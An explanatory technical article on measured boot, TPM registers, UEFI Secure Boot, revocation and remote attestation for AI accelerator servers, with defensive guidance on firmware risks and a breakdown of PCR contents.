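# Measured boot, TPM registers and remote attestation for AI accelerator servers

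## Why a GPU server has to prove how it booted, and the parts involved

In remote attestation, one computer sends another a signed account of the software it has started, so that the recipient can decide whether to trust the sender. On a server with GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI) or other AI accelerators, part of that account comes from a security chip called the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Measured boot records each stage of startup in the TPM before that stage runs.

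Suppose an operator is about to copy a language model's weights, or a customer's medical records, to a server with eight GPUs in a rented data centre. Before sending the data, the operator wants evidence that nobody has changed the server's firmware or operating system. The correct network address and operating system version number are weak evidence, because altered software could give the same responses.

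Google checks its own data centre machines this way. Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) describes a design in which the service that hands out work first challenges the machine, compares its answers with a policy written for that one machine, and releases jobs and user data only if they match. Model owners can protect their weights in the same way, using a server that withholds the model, or the key that decrypts it, until the receiving machine has passed the check. The accelerator host is the whole receiving server, including its CPU, firmware, management controller and network cards.

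### Firmware, and the parts that run it

Firmware is the low-level software that controls a device's hardware. The US standards institute NIST explains that it is stored in non-volatile memory, so it survives a loss of power. It runs first when the power comes on, which gives it control over everything that starts afterwards. Reinstalling the operating system rewrites the disks but normally does not change the firmware chips. Security tools also help little, since most run inside the operating system. The US National Security Agency's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) describes bootkits, malware that runs in the earliest stages of startup, as entirely out of reach of anti-malware products that monitor the user's software.

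In 2019 the security company Eclypsium tested whether a firmware change would survive IBM's clean-up of a rented cloud server. Its researchers rented a whole physical server and changed the firmware of its baseboard management controller (BMC), the small computer on a server board that manages the server independently of the main CPU. They also added a user account to the BMC, then returned the server. According to Threatpost, they kept requesting servers from a different cloud account until they got the same one back, which they recognised by its serial numbers. IBM's clean-up had removed the extra user account but left the firmware change, the old BMC logs and the same BMC root password. The Register (2019) pointed out that Eclypsium sells firmware security products, so it had an interest in the result. The test covered only one provider, so it doesn't show how common the problem is, but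 it does show that a provider can wipe a server for the next customer and miss the firmware.

A GPU server contains a lot of firmware that a check could miss. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* lists 21 entries in the August 2026 firmware release for one current eight-GPU machine, and some entries cover several identical parts.

| Part | What it does | Firmware listed for the DGX B300 |
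|---|---|---|
| CPU and its boot firmware | Initialises the hardware and starts the operating system | System BIOS |
| BMC | Monitors, updates and restarts the server | BMC firmware |
| GPUs | Run the AI workload | Video BIOS (VBIOS) |
| GPU tray electronics | Manage and connect the GPU tray | Management controller (HMC), programmable logic (FPGA) |
| Network cards and DPUs | Carry traffic; a DPU (data processing unit) also runs software of its own | ConnectX-8, BlueField-3, Intel network card |
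| Switches | Link the GPUs to one another, and devices to the CPU | NVSwitch, Broadcom PCIe switches |
| Security chips | Check or record other firmware | External roots of trust, TPM |
| Board logic, power and storage | Control signals, supply power, hold data | Programmable logic (CPLDs), power supplies, drives |

The BMC deserves particular suspicion. The internet company Cloudflare notes that it can update the boot firmware and power-cycle the host, and malware can sometimes reach it from the host as well as over the network. Administrators use the same two routes. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide* explains how to install firmware through the BMC's network interface and from the host's operating system.

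A DPU is almost a second server inside the first. BlueField-3 has programmable Arm cores, and a record of what the main CPU booted does not cover what those cores booted. Google's machines therefore have separate components that measure and report, such as one for the CPU and another for a network card. GPUs can also report their own firmware measurements through a standard called SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model).

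The approved firmware also changes over time. Between NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.1* and the August release, the BMC firmware went from version 01.01.25 to 01.01.44 and the system BIOS from 01.00.06 to 01.00.08. "Unaltered" therefore has to mean "on the operator's list of approved versions", and somebody has to keep that list up to date.

### Hashes, signatures and the TPM

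A hash function turns an input of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one bit gives an unrelated hash, and there is no known practical way to construct a second input with the same hash as a given one. A 32-byte hash can therefore identify a firmware image of many megabytes. A measurement is a hash of a piece of code or configuration, taken before the server uses it. A reference value, or golden value, is the hash that a checker expects from approved software.

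A matching hash identifies the software, but a digital signature is needed to establish who reported it. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature over a message, and anyone with the public key can check it. The checker learns whose public key it is from a certificate, in which an authority signs a statement tying the key to a person, company or device. The authority may need a certificate too, forming a chain that ends in a root key the checker has already decided to trust. For a TPM, that root key normally belongs to the chip's manufacturer.

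Signatures do not expire on their own, so an attacker could save a clean report and replay it after changing the firmware. To prevent this, the checker sends a new random number, called a nonce, with each request and accepts only a signed report that includes it.

The code that the host has to report on begins with UEFI (Unified Extensible Firmware Interface) firmware. UEFI is the standard for boot firmware on modern PCs and servers. It succeeded BIOS, and people still call it by that name. The NSA divides a UEFI startup into six phases. The firmware sets up basic resources, prepares its security checks, starts storage, graphics and network devices, and then picks a disk partition to boot from. The bootloader takes over next, followed by the operating system's kernel. Code from several companies runs in this sequence, and each stage can tamper with the next.

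The TPM was developed because, as *Trusted Platform Module Evolution* (Osborn and Challener, 2013) puts it, "software cannot effectively verify itself." Malware that runs with the same privileges as an antivirus program can switch that program off. The record of how the machine booted therefore has to be stored outside main memory. The designers also wanted a part that would add no more than a dollar to the price of a PC, so they made the TPM a passive chip that only responds to commands.

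The parts of the TPM that matter for measured boot are its 24 platform configuration registers (PCRs) and some keys. Software cannot write a value directly into the PCRs that hold the boot record. It can only extend a PCR, which replaces the old value with the hash of that value joined to a new measurement. Later code can therefore add to the record but not remove anything from it. Because a PCR holds only the final hash, the host keeps a list of the individual measurements, called the event log, outside the TPM. The TPM has a certified identity key, the endorsement key, and uses a separate attestation key to sign a quote, which is a statement of selected PCR values that includes the checker's nonce.

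A TPM measures nothing by itself. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues make this point in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* to explain why another component has to send it measurements. The first component to do so is the root of trust for measurement. Nothing earlier measures that component, so the checker has to trust it outright, which is why Osborn and Challener want it completely write-protected. If flawed firmware sends the TPM the hash of good code and then runs something else, the quote will still carry a valid signature.

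The standard goes back to the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, which computer companies founded in 1999. In April 2003, Microsoft, Intel, IBM, AMD, Hewlett-Packard and others formed its successor, the Trusted Computing Group, which planned to adopt the alliance's specifications (Fisher, *Trusted Computing Group Forms*, 2003). TPM 1.2 followed that November. It was tied to RSA for encryption and signatures and to SHA-1 for hashing. This became a problem in 2005, when researchers cut the estimated work of finding two inputs with the same SHA-1 hash from 2^80 evaluations to 2^69. The group could not simply replace SHA-1 with SHA-256, because the extra 12 bytes made the chip's key structure too large for RSA to encrypt in one step. It redesigned the structure instead, and TPM 2.0, published in 2014, refers to algorithms by number from a separate list that can be extended. A revision announced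 in Trusted Computing Group's *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026) adds two algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers, one usable for endorsement keys and the other for attestation keys.

### Blocking and recording

UEFI also has a mechanism called Secure Boot, which people often confuse with measured boot. Secure Boot checks each piece of boot code against lists of accepted and revoked certificates and hashes, and refuses to run code that fails. It needs no network. Measured boot records the hash of each piece of code and then runs it, even if the code is bad. *TPMSpy* (Lacko and Švenda, 2026) describes the difference as one of timing: Secure Boot verifies code before it runs, while measured boot leaves verification to a remote party afterwards.

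Suppose an intruder replaces the bootloader with an older release that has a known security hole. The vendor's signature on the old release is still valid, so Secure Boot lets it run unless the revocation list already covers it. Measured boot also lets it run, but records a different hash, so a checker that accepts only the current release will reject the host. Secure Boot would have blocked an unsigned bootloader, whereas measured boot would only have recorded its hash, which gives no protection if nobody checks the record.

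Osborn and Challener call measured boot "much more comprehensive" than Secure Boot, and it does cover more, but only Secure Boot prevents anything by itself. It is sensible to run both and to check that both are running. The NSA warns that some administrators assume Secure Boot is on because TPM attestation is working, but attestation can work without it. Secure Boot cannot prove its state to an outside party by itself, so a remote checker relies on the TPM, which records the Secure Boot keys and lists in PCR 7.

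### Who checks, and against whom

Measured boot leaves the judgement to another party. The usual names for the parties come from the architecture by Birkholz and colleagues, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2023. The attester, here the accelerator host, produces evidence about itself. The verifier checks that evidence against a policy and reference values. The relying party uses the verifier's result to make the practical decision, such as whether to release a decryption key. Manufacturers certify the keys in the hardware and often supply the reference values.

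In the eight-GPU case, the verifier sends a nonce, and the host returns a quote with its event log. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, recomputes the PCR values from the log, and compares the logged measurements with its reference values. The server that holds the model weights is the relying party, and it may also be the verifier. If the two are separate, the host can get a result from the verifier and present it to the relying party, as a traveller presents a passport. Alternatively, the host can give its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier. The host can reuse a passport-style result with several relying parties, though the result gets older in the meantime.

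How much a passing result is worth depends on who might have interfered with the host. Five kinds of attacker matter here.

- A remote intruder breaks in through a software flaw and then alters the bootloader or firmware so as to survive a reinstallation. Measured boot is well suited to catching this at the next startup. It is much weaker against an intruder who changes nothing on disk or in firmware and lives only in the memory of running programs.
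- A malicious administrator has legitimate access to the BMC and the update tools. Google gives the BMC no privileges in the check: it only carries measurements that other components have signed, so altering them would break the signatures. But an administrator who can also edit the reference values can approve the altered firmware, which is a reason to put those values in other hands.
- A previous tenant had full control of the same physical machine and may have left something behind, as Eclypsium did.
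- A supply-chain tamperer changes hardware or software before the operator ever receives it. Attestation can catch a substitution made after the vendor computed its reference values. If the tampering happened inside the vendor's own build system, the bad code has the expected hash, and so Google puts considerable effort into protecting its build pipeline.
- A person with physical access can attach equipment to the board. Lacko and Švenda cite published attacks that force a separate TPM chip to reset and then feed it a fabricated set of good measurements. Birkholz and colleagues note that an owner may for this reason choose to trust only devices on its own premises, an option that the operator in a rented data centre does not have.

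## Enforcing signatures with Secure Boot and the hardware check beneath it

Secure Boot is part of the firmware, so an intruder who can rewrite the firmware can remove its signature checks. Many servers therefore have the CPU verify the first part of the firmware before running it, with a key that software cannot change. From there each stage checks the next. The UEFI firmware checks a bootloader, the bootloader checks the Linux kernel, and the kernel checks its modules, including the GPU driver.

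### The CPU's check of the first firmware

Intel's version is called Boot Guard. At power-on, the CPU loads a small module signed by Intel before it runs any of the board maker's code. The module hashes the board maker's public key and compares it with the hash the maker burned into fuses during manufacture. If the hashes match, the module uses the key to check a signed manifest, which contains the hash of the first block of UEFI firmware. That block then has to check the rest of the firmware, using code from the firmware vendor.

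AMD's Platform Secure Boot does the same job with a separate security processor inside the CPU package. This processor starts from read-only code, checks AMD's firmware, and then checks the server maker's signature on the UEFI firmware. The fuses are in the CPU, so a CPU from one maker's server might not start in another's.

The operator has little to decide here, because nobody can reset the fuses. Before buying, it can ask whether the maker has set them and whether Boot Guard is configured to stop the server when the check fails, or only to measure the firmware and let it run. If the maker left the fuses unset, anyone able to rewrite the flash chip can control the server from the first board firmware it runs. Even if the fuses are set, the operator depends on the maker to keep its private key secret. In 2023 extortionists published files stolen from the board maker MSI, including Boot Guard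 private keys.

### PK, KEK, db and dbx

Once the UEFI firmware is running, it uses four variables to decide what else may run. These variables are stored in a writable region of the same flash chip as the firmware.

| Variable | What it holds | What it authorises |
|---|---|---|
| PK (platform key) | One certificate, usually the server maker's | Changes to the KEK; it can also sign changes to db and dbx |
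| KEK (key exchange key) | Certificates, usually the server maker's and Microsoft's | Changes to db and dbx |
| db (allow list) | Certificates and hashes | Running any boot program that matches, unless dbx forbids it |
| dbx (deny list) | Certificates and hashes | Nothing: a match blocks the program |

A program that matches neither list does not run. The PK and KEK control who may edit the lists and are not used to check boot programs. In the usual arrangement, Microsoft can therefore add and revoke boot software on a server but cannot replace the server maker's PK.

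The PK also affects which mode the machine is in. Under the UEFI Forum's *Secure Boot and Driver Signing*, the chapter of the standard that defines these variables, a machine without a PK is in setup mode and accepts unsigned changes to the keys and lists. Enrolling a PK moves it to user mode, where changes must be signed. Deployed mode is harder to leave, since that requires an authenticated deletion of the PK or a secure platform-specific method. Audit mode logs the result of each check but runs everything. The standard also warns about management processors that could bypass Secure Boot. On an accelerator host, this applies to the BMC, since many BMCs can reset the Secure Boot keys remotely.

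The NSA notes that some machines with Secure Boot enabled skip checks on frequently used or unchanged components, such as a storage controller's driver, to boot faster. A full-audit setting, where the firmware offers one, suits GPU servers better because they restart so rarely that a slower boot matters little.

### From the bootloader to the GPU driver

Most Linux servers start with shim, a small bootloader that Microsoft signs for each distribution. Shim contains the distribution's own certificate and uses it to check the next program. Red Hat or Canonical can then release a new kernel without asking Microsoft to sign it.

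The next program is usually GRUB, which finds a kernel on disk or over the network and loads it. GRUB is vulnerable because it does so much. Microsoft says it parses image files, fonts, network protocols and many file systems. It also says GRUB is written in a memory-unsafe language and runs without the protections an operating system gives its programs. Microsoft's researchers, helped by the company's AI tool Security Copilot, reported 11 GRUB vulnerabilities that the maintainers fixed in February 2025.

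A unified kernel image (UKI), which can replace GRUB, combines the kernel, its command line and the initial RAM disk (the temporary file system used early in startup) in one signed file. With an ordinary GRUB setup, the signature covers the kernel but usually not the command line or initial RAM disk, so an intruder with root access can alter them without invalidating the signature. Each change to the command line requires building and signing a new UKI. This is easier to manage for a fleet of identical GPU hosts than for servers that each need different settings.

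The kernel then has to continue the checks. Whether it does depends on its configuration, and a kernel that accepts unsigned modules undoes much of the work before it, because a module runs with the kernel's full privileges. The GPU driver is the module most likely to cause trouble, since operators often install it separately from the distribution. There are two common ways to get a signed one:

- Install a prebuilt driver that the distribution has signed. The operator then has no signing key to protect, but has to wait for the distribution to support a new driver version.
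- Build the driver and sign it with a Machine Owner Key (MOK), a key that the operator adds to shim's own allow list. This works with any driver version. Automatic build tools often keep the private key on the host, however, where an intruder with root access can use it to sign a malicious module. It is safer to sign on a separate build server and send only the finished module to the hosts.

Adding a MOK requires a person at the console during boot. *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot*, a July 2026 study by the security company ESET, describes this as physical access, but on a server the BMC's remote console usually works just as well. Checking the driver's signature also does not verify the GPU's firmware, which the GPU checks itself.

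### Microsoft's certificate or the operator's own keys

By default, db contains Microsoft's third-party certificate, which lets standard Linux distributions boot without any work by the operator. The certificate also permits every other program that Microsoft has signed with the matching key and not revoked, including disk-wiping tools and PC diagnostics that a GPU server will never need.

An operator can instead enrol its own PK, KEK and db certificate, and sign its own UKI. The host then does not need shim, and db can be as short as the operator likes, but the operator has to protect the private keys, sign every update, and keep a way to recover a host that will not boot. Using a separate PK for each server limits the damage if one private key leaks, but the NSA cautions that the operator must then sign every KEK change separately for each machine.

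Many add-in cards carry an option ROM, a small driver that the UEFI firmware runs to set up the card. Microsoft's 2011 third-party certificate covers option ROMs as well as bootloaders, so if the operator removes it, a network card may stop working during boot. The replacement certificates separate the two uses, so a machine can now trust option ROMs without trusting third-party bootloaders (Microsoft, 2025). For older cards, the operator can add the hash of each option ROM to db and update the hash whenever the card's firmware changes.

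An operator with a large fleet of identical hosts seems better off enrolling its own keys along with the option ROM certificate. A small operator that cannot staff a signing service is probably safer using Microsoft's certificate and installing revocation updates promptly. In either case, an operator can still install Microsoft's dbx updates if it keeps Microsoft's KEK alongside its own. A tenant may have no choice if the data centre holds the PK.

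### Revoking by hash and by version number

Revocation was designed to block a vulnerable signed program by adding its hash to dbx, but this scales badly. In 2020, the response to a GRUB flaw called BootHole added three certificates and 150 hashes to dbx. These took up 10 kB of the 32 kB typically available, according to ESET's account of the proposal for a replacement. Some older machines ran out of room.

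Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT) blocks vulnerable boot components by version number. Each component, such as shim or GRUB, carries a generation number inside its signed file, and its developers raise the number when they ship a security fix. Shim stores the lowest acceptable number for each component in a variable called SbatLevel. At every boot, it checks itself and then each program it loads, and refuses to run any with a lower number. Raising one minimum can therefore block every older build of a component from every distribution. Only shim 15.3 and later enforces these minimums, and the firmware does not, so the firmware's revocation list (dbx) still has to block older shims.

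Operators need both mechanisms and have to apply them in the right order. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, advises updating trusted certificates and boot programs before dbx. Its *Microsoft-signed UEFI shim bootloaders vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* warns that the reverse order can make a host reject its newly updated boot software. Before updating the fleet, operators should run a trial on one host of each model and include the rescue media, which often contain an old bootloader. The trial should be short, because an intruder can use the revoked program until dbx blocks it.

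### What the 2026 certificate expiry required

Three Microsoft certificates that had anchored Secure Boot since 2011 expired during 2026.

| Certificate | Expired | Replacement | Used to sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA 2011 | 24 June | Microsoft Corporation KEK 2K CA 2023 | Updates to db and dbx |
| Microsoft Corporation UEFI CA 2011 | 27 June | Microsoft UEFI CA 2023 | Third-party bootloaders, including shim |
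| The same certificate | 27 June | Microsoft Option ROM UEFI CA 2023 | Option ROMs |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA 2011 | 19 October | Windows UEFI CA 2023 | The Windows bootloader |

Servers still boot after the old certificates expire because firmware does not check expiry dates at boot, according to AlmaLinux's guide *UEFI Secure Boot*. However, Microsoft can no longer sign anything new with the old keys. Hosts without the 2023 certificates will keep running, but their protection will go out of date. Those missing the third-party certificate will refuse future shims, and those missing the KEK may be unable to install future revocations.

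Updating a Linux accelerator host meant adding the 2023 certificates to the KEK and db, then installing a shim that either generation of firmware accepts. By 10 June, Red Hat had released shims signed with both the 2011 and 2023 keys for all its supported x86 releases. Its shim for Arm servers has only the 2023 signature, so those servers need the new certificate from the start. Red Hat's *Secure Boot Certificate Changes in 2026* recommends installing the certificates with fwupd, a Linux firmware update tool. It also warns that some HP and Fujitsu machines failed to boot after a db update and need a full firmware update first. On Windows Server, administrators have to start the certificate update manually, according to Microsoft's *Prepare your servers for Secure Boot certificate updates* (2026).

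Operators can easily forget that a db update changes PCR 7, which can lock encrypted disks and make a verifier reject a healthy host. Another easy mistake is to retire the 2011 certificate by adding it to dbx. As Red Hat explains, firmware won't run a program if dbx contains any of the keys that signed it, so the new shim would fail despite its valid 2023 signature. Option ROMs signed with the 2011 key would fail too.

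Replacing the Key Exchange Key (KEK) was awkward because only the holder of the Platform Key (PK) can authorise the change, so Microsoft's update depended on each hardware maker. *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a UEFI Forum white paper (Yao and Brogan, 2026), proposes letting an existing KEK approve an additional one. It also proposes accepting a program with one revoked signature if another is still valid. These proposals are drafts, and current firmware need not follow them.

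### Signed programs that bypass the checks

Expiry also did not block old programs with valid signatures. In February 2026 ESET reported 11 such shims to CERT/CC, all version 0.9 or older. Each could bypass Secure Boot on any machine that trusted the 2011 third-party certificate, whatever operating system it ran. They came from old releases of Red Hat Enterprise Linux, CentOS, Oracle Linux and openSUSE, and from other products, including a disk-wiping tool and the software for Finland's school-leaving exams. An intruder with administrative rights could install a copy, so an operator was exposed even if it had never used any of these products.

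Most of the danger came from the other programs the shims accepted. Each shim accepted between fewer than ten and almost a hundred, many of them old copies of GRUB with published vulnerabilities. The shims also predated SBAT, so they did not enforce its minimum versions. Some had a bug of their own. A signed file records the length of its signature in two places, and the revocation check read one while the signature check read the other. A tampered file could therefore make the revocation check examine the wrong data and still pass the signature check. Shim's developers had fixed this bug about ten years earlier, but nobody had revoked the old builds.

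Microsoft revoked all 11 on 9 June 2026, almost four months after the report. There are probably more. Public review of shims before signing began only in 2017, and ESET says nobody can reliably count the older ones that machines still trust.

Server and PC makers sign programs too. CERT/CC's *Vendor-signed UEFI applications found vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026), published on 18 June as VU#457458, lists 11 UEFI shells and one copy of GRUB, signed by companies including Acer, AMD, ASUS and Gigabyte. A UEFI shell is a command line for diagnostics that runs before the operating system. The listed shells had commands that could change memory or firmware variables, which is enough to defeat the signature check. The flaw affects only machines whose db contains the maker's certificate, so fewer machines are exposed than with the shims. Removing Microsoft's third-party certificate gives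 no protection, because these programs don't rely on it.

In VU#718077, published on 8 September, the shell is inside the firmware. Makers often include one for support staff and hide it when Secure Boot is on. CERT/CC's *UEFI Shell module embedded in SPI Flash can be used to bypass* (2026) reports that an attacker who can change the boot entries could reach it anyway. The firmware suppliers AMI and Insyde confirmed that some of their products were affected, as did Gigabyte and Cisco, whose UCS servers had a variant of the problem. Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Lenovo and Supermicro were still listed as "unknown". The remedy is a firmware update, because some firmware lets its built-in programs run without a signature and a new dbx entry may not block the shell.

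### What a verifier can still see

Measured boot exposes an old shim on disk in the same way as any outdated bootloader. A verifier that accepts only the hashes of current shims will reject the host, even if the host's dbx is years out of date. The same holds for a signed shell on disk.

The verifier must compare the hashes of the boot programs. If it checks only the Secure Boot settings and the certificate that validated the shim, it may miss an old shim, because the same Microsoft certificate validates both old and current versions.

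The built-in shell is harder to detect because it is part of the approved firmware image, so the image's hash matches the expected value. An added boot entry may appear in the event log, if the firmware measures boot entries and the verifier has a rule about them. After that, an attacker who can write to memory may be able to interfere with the firmware's measuring code, so the verifier should place little trust in the rest of the log. The verifier's best defence is to reject firmware versions known to contain the flaw.

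### Checking that enforcement is on

An "enabled" message alone does not show that Secure Boot is enforcing signatures. The NSA describes machines infected with the BlackLotus bootkit that kept reporting Secure Boot as active and enforcing after the bootloader had stopped enforcing it. For Amazon's EC2 cloud service, AWS's *How UEFI Secure Boot works with Amazon EC2 instances* gives the default as disabled and in setup mode, so an operator who assumes otherwise has no enforcement. A proper acceptance test for a new host covers the following.

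- **Mode.** The UEFI variable SecureBoot must be 1 and SetupMode must be 0. On Linux, `mokutil --sb-state` reports the state, and also warns if someone has turned off checking inside shim. Audit mode and any "permissive" setting count as off, and the legacy BIOS option (CSM) should be disabled.
- **Keys.** `mokutil --pk`, `--kek` and `--db` list the certificates. Each should have a known owner and be in the right variable. A PK with "test" in its name is a serious fault: in the PKfail case, makers shipped machines with test keys, some of which had leaked.
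- **Revocations.** The tool `uefi-dbx-audit` shows whether dbx is current. The read-only variable SbatLevelRT shows the minimum versions that shim is enforcing.
- **Kernel and driver.** `modinfo nvidia` shows who signed an NVIDIA driver. The kernel should also refuse an unsigned test module.
- **CPU check.** `fwupdmgr security` reports, on supported hardware, whether Boot Guard is active or the AMD fuses are set. If it cannot tell, the operator has to ask the maker.
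- **Refusal.** On a spare host of the same model, an unsigned boot program and a revoked one should both fail to start. This tests the behaviour itself, where the other checks mostly read settings.

All the commands run on the host, so an intruder who controls its kernel can falsify their output. The output is reliable on a new machine started from trusted media. For a host already in service, the verifier should take the Secure Boot state from the TPM's signed record and compare it with the values the commands gave when the machine was new.

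## Recording the firmware stages in the TPM's registers

The firmware writes its measurements to PCRs 0 to 7, and the operating system and its loader mostly use PCRs 8 to 15. To find out why a host's record changed, an operator needs to know how a register gets its value and which measurements go into which register.

### The extend operation

When a server starts, PCRs 0 to 15 normally contain only zeros. Each extend operation then updates one of them as follows:

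`PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)`

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and the two bars mean that the TPM joins the values end to end before hashing them.

To show the effect with small numbers, we can replace H with h(x, y) = (7x + y) mod 101, where x is the old value, y is the measurement, and "mod 101" means the remainder after division by 101. The register starts at 0.

- Extending 5 gives 7 × 0 + 5 = 5. Extending 9 next gives 7 × 5 + 9 = 44.
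- Extending 9 first gives 9. Extending 5 next gives 7 × 9 + 5 = 68.

The final value depends on the order of the measurements as well as their contents.

A real hash function must be one-way, but the toy function lets anyone work backwards from the result to the input. Suppose that an approved boot ends at 68 and an intruder's altered boot has reached 44. The intruder needs a y for which 7 × 44 + y leaves the remainder 68. Since 308 leaves 5, the answer is 63, and extending 63 hides the tampering. With SHA-256, the intruder would need an input that starts with the current PCR value and hashes to the approved one, and nobody knows a practical way to find it. A later stage can therefore add entries but cannot cancel an earlier one. This helps only if the entry for the bad code is in the register before that code starts, so each stage has to measure the next one before running it.

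The simplest real case is a PCR with a single entry. Shortly before it starts an operating system, the firmware extends a marker called a separator, normally four zero bytes. On many machines PCRs 3 and 6 receive nothing else. Snowflake2's *Unknown bzImage hash creates digest extending PCR 4 in TPM 2 eventlog* (2025), a post on the Arch Linux forum, includes a log with the separator's SHA-256 hash:

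`df3f619804a92fdb4057192dc43dd748ea778adc52bc498ce80524c014b81119`

The TPM joins this to the register's 32 zero bytes and hashes the resulting 64 bytes, which gives:

`3d458cfe55cc03ea1f443f1562beec8df51c75e14a9fcf9a7234a13f198e7969`

strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events*, part of the documentation for a VPN program, lists this value for both PCR 3 and PCR 6 on a different machine. Anyone with Linux can reproduce it:

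`(head -c 32 /dev/zero; head -c 4 /dev/zero | sha256sum | cut -c1-64 | xxd -r -p) | sha256sum`

### What an event log entry contains

A PCR value built from dozens of entries can't be interpreted without the event log. In Snowflake2's log, each entry has a number, a PCR index, an event type, one or more hashes, and event data with its length. Entry 35, for example, is an `EV_SEPARATOR` event in PCR 4 with the hash above and four bytes of data, `00000000`. Some entries are only informative, such as the first, which gives the version of the log format. The firmware marks these `EV_NO_ACTION` and does not extend them into a PCR.

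A separator's hash is computed from its event data. A boot program's hash covers the program's code but not the event data, which gives the program's size, memory address and device path (the firmware's notation for where it found the file). An intruder could therefore edit a boot program's event data without causing a mismatch with the PCR. Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023), the standard for these measurements, calls the log "valuable but untrusted information".

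As an optional remedy, the same standard lets the firmware store a hash of the log in the TPM's permanent storage, once before it runs any code that the server maker didn't supply and again before it hands over to the operating system loader. Trusted Computing Group's *Errata for TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile for TPM 2.0* (2026) explains that the requirements for this storage were accidentally left out of version 1.07 of the TPM profile and still apply. The server maker has to set up the storage in the factory, so an operator who wants this protection should ask about it before buying.

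The logged hash of a boot program also differs from the one `sha256sum` gives for the file, because the firmware uses Microsoft's Authenticode method, which leaves out certain parts of the file, including its signature. Snowflake2 reproduced the bootloader's hash that way but not the kernel's. In 2026 another forum user, kalamoo, investigated a similar mismatch on a virtual machine and found that 12 bytes of the kernel file had changed between loading and measurement. Those bytes held details such as the address of the command line, and kalamoo suspected that QEMU, the virtual machine software, had filled them in. The hashes matched once the same 12 bytes were changed in the original file. An operator who calculates expected hashes from files should therefore test them against a real boot.

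### From power-on to the operating system loader

The log that strongSwan publishes comes from an Intel machine running Ubuntu and has 136 extended entries. The first 57 cover the boot process from power-on to GRUB.

The record starts with the static root of trust for measurement, called static because it begins at power-on and everything afterwards depends on it. On a simple machine, this is the first block of UEFI firmware, which measures its own version and then the code it is about to start. On strongSwan's machine, the first entry is labelled "Boot Guard Measured S-CRTM". S-CRTM stands for static core root of trust for measurement, and the label means Intel's Boot Guard module sent the TPM a hash before any UEFI code ran.

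The TPM can distinguish the two cases because it accepts commands at five privilege levels, called localities. Ordinary software uses locality 0, while Boot Guard uses locality 3, which mjg59's *Reconstructing an invalid TPM event log* (2023) describes as available only to the CPU. Starting the TPM from locality 3 makes PCR 0 begin at 3 instead of 0, so firmware on a machine without Boot Guard cannot imitate the result. The log records the starting locality in an informative entry. Dasharo, a firmware distribution, warns that `tpm2_eventlog` before version 5.6 and `fwupd` before 1.8.0 ignored this entry and calculated the wrong PCR 0.

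No event log exists when Boot Guard makes its measurements, so the UEFI firmware has to reconstruct the missing entries afterwards. On one machine that mjg59 examined, the firmware got the PCR 7 entry wrong, so the log did not match the register and nobody could tell from it whether Secure Boot had been on. mjg59 recorded the electrical traffic to the TPM during startup, found the hash that Boot Guard had sent, and put it in the log. Replaying the log then produced the register's value. A mismatch can therefore come from a firmware bug as well as from an attack.

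The rest of the board's firmware is measured next. *Understanding the Trusted Boot Chain Implementation* (Yao and Zimmer, 2020) describes how EDK II, an open-source UEFI implementation, hashes each firmware volume as a whole and skips volumes that Boot Guard has already measured. A firmware volume is a section of the flash image that contains many modules, so a changed hash shows which volume changed but not which module.

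The firmware must record the Secure Boot settings in PCR 7 before it runs any code that it has not authenticated as the server maker's. strongSwan's log has five entries for these settings, followed by PCR 7's separator. Later entries record the db certificate or hash that approved each boot program. Each certificate or hash is recorded only once, so a second program approved by the same certificate adds no entry.

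The firmware measures drivers from add-in cards, including option ROMs, into PCR 2, and strongSwan's machine had nine entries there. Drivers that the server maker builds into the firmware belong in PCR 0. Moving a card to another slot can change the order in which the firmware measures the drivers, so PCR 2 may change even though every driver's hash is the same.

The firmware also measures the boot variables, which list the boot options and the order to try them in. These take up 14 entries in PCR 1. The firmware then records in PCR 4 that it is about to call a boot option, and extends a separator into each of PCRs 0 to 6. Under the standard, the separator marks the point where the firmware gives up control of the measurements. If the firmware failed to make a required measurement, it must instead extend the hash of `00000001` into PCRs 0 to 7, so that the failed boot cannot produce the normal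 values.

After the separators, the log lists the disk's partition table (PCR 5), the certificate that approved the first loader (PCR 7), and the loader's hash (PCR 4). It then lists the certificate that approved GRUB (PCR 7) and GRUB's hash (PCR 4). After that, GRUB begins recording its commands and files in PCRs 8 and 9.

The last step is the call that ends the firmware's boot services and gives the operating system control. The firmware records the call and its success in PCR 5, but the operating system may already have copied the log by then. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *TPM Event Log*, the firmware also writes late entries to a second table, and the kernel's TPM driver joins the two. A tool that reads only the first table will calculate the wrong value for PCR 5.

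### What belongs in PCRs 0 to 7

The middle column follows the Trusted Computing Group's profile.

| PCR | Contents | What commonly changes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Root of trust, server maker's firmware and built-in drivers | A firmware update |
| 1 | Platform configuration, boot order and boot entries | A BIOS setting or a new boot entry |
| 2 | Drivers and programs from add-in cards | A new, moved or updated card |
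| 3 | Configuration of those drivers and programs | A card's settings, such as its RAID layout |
| 4 | Boot manager code, boot attempts and the operating system loader | A bootloader update or an extra boot attempt |
| 5 | Boot manager configuration and the partition table | Repartitioning the boot disk |
| 6 | Whatever the server maker chooses | Depends on the maker |
| 7 | Secure Boot policy | A change to the keys or the revocation list |

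Yao and Zimmer offer a way to remember most of the PCR assignments. Even-numbered PCRs are for code and odd-numbered PCRs are for configuration. PCRs 0 and 1 are for the server maker, 2 and 3 for third parties, and 4 and 5 for starting the operating system. PCRs 6 and 7 do not fit the pattern. CPU microcode, the updatable code inside the processor, can go into either PCR 0 or PCR 1.

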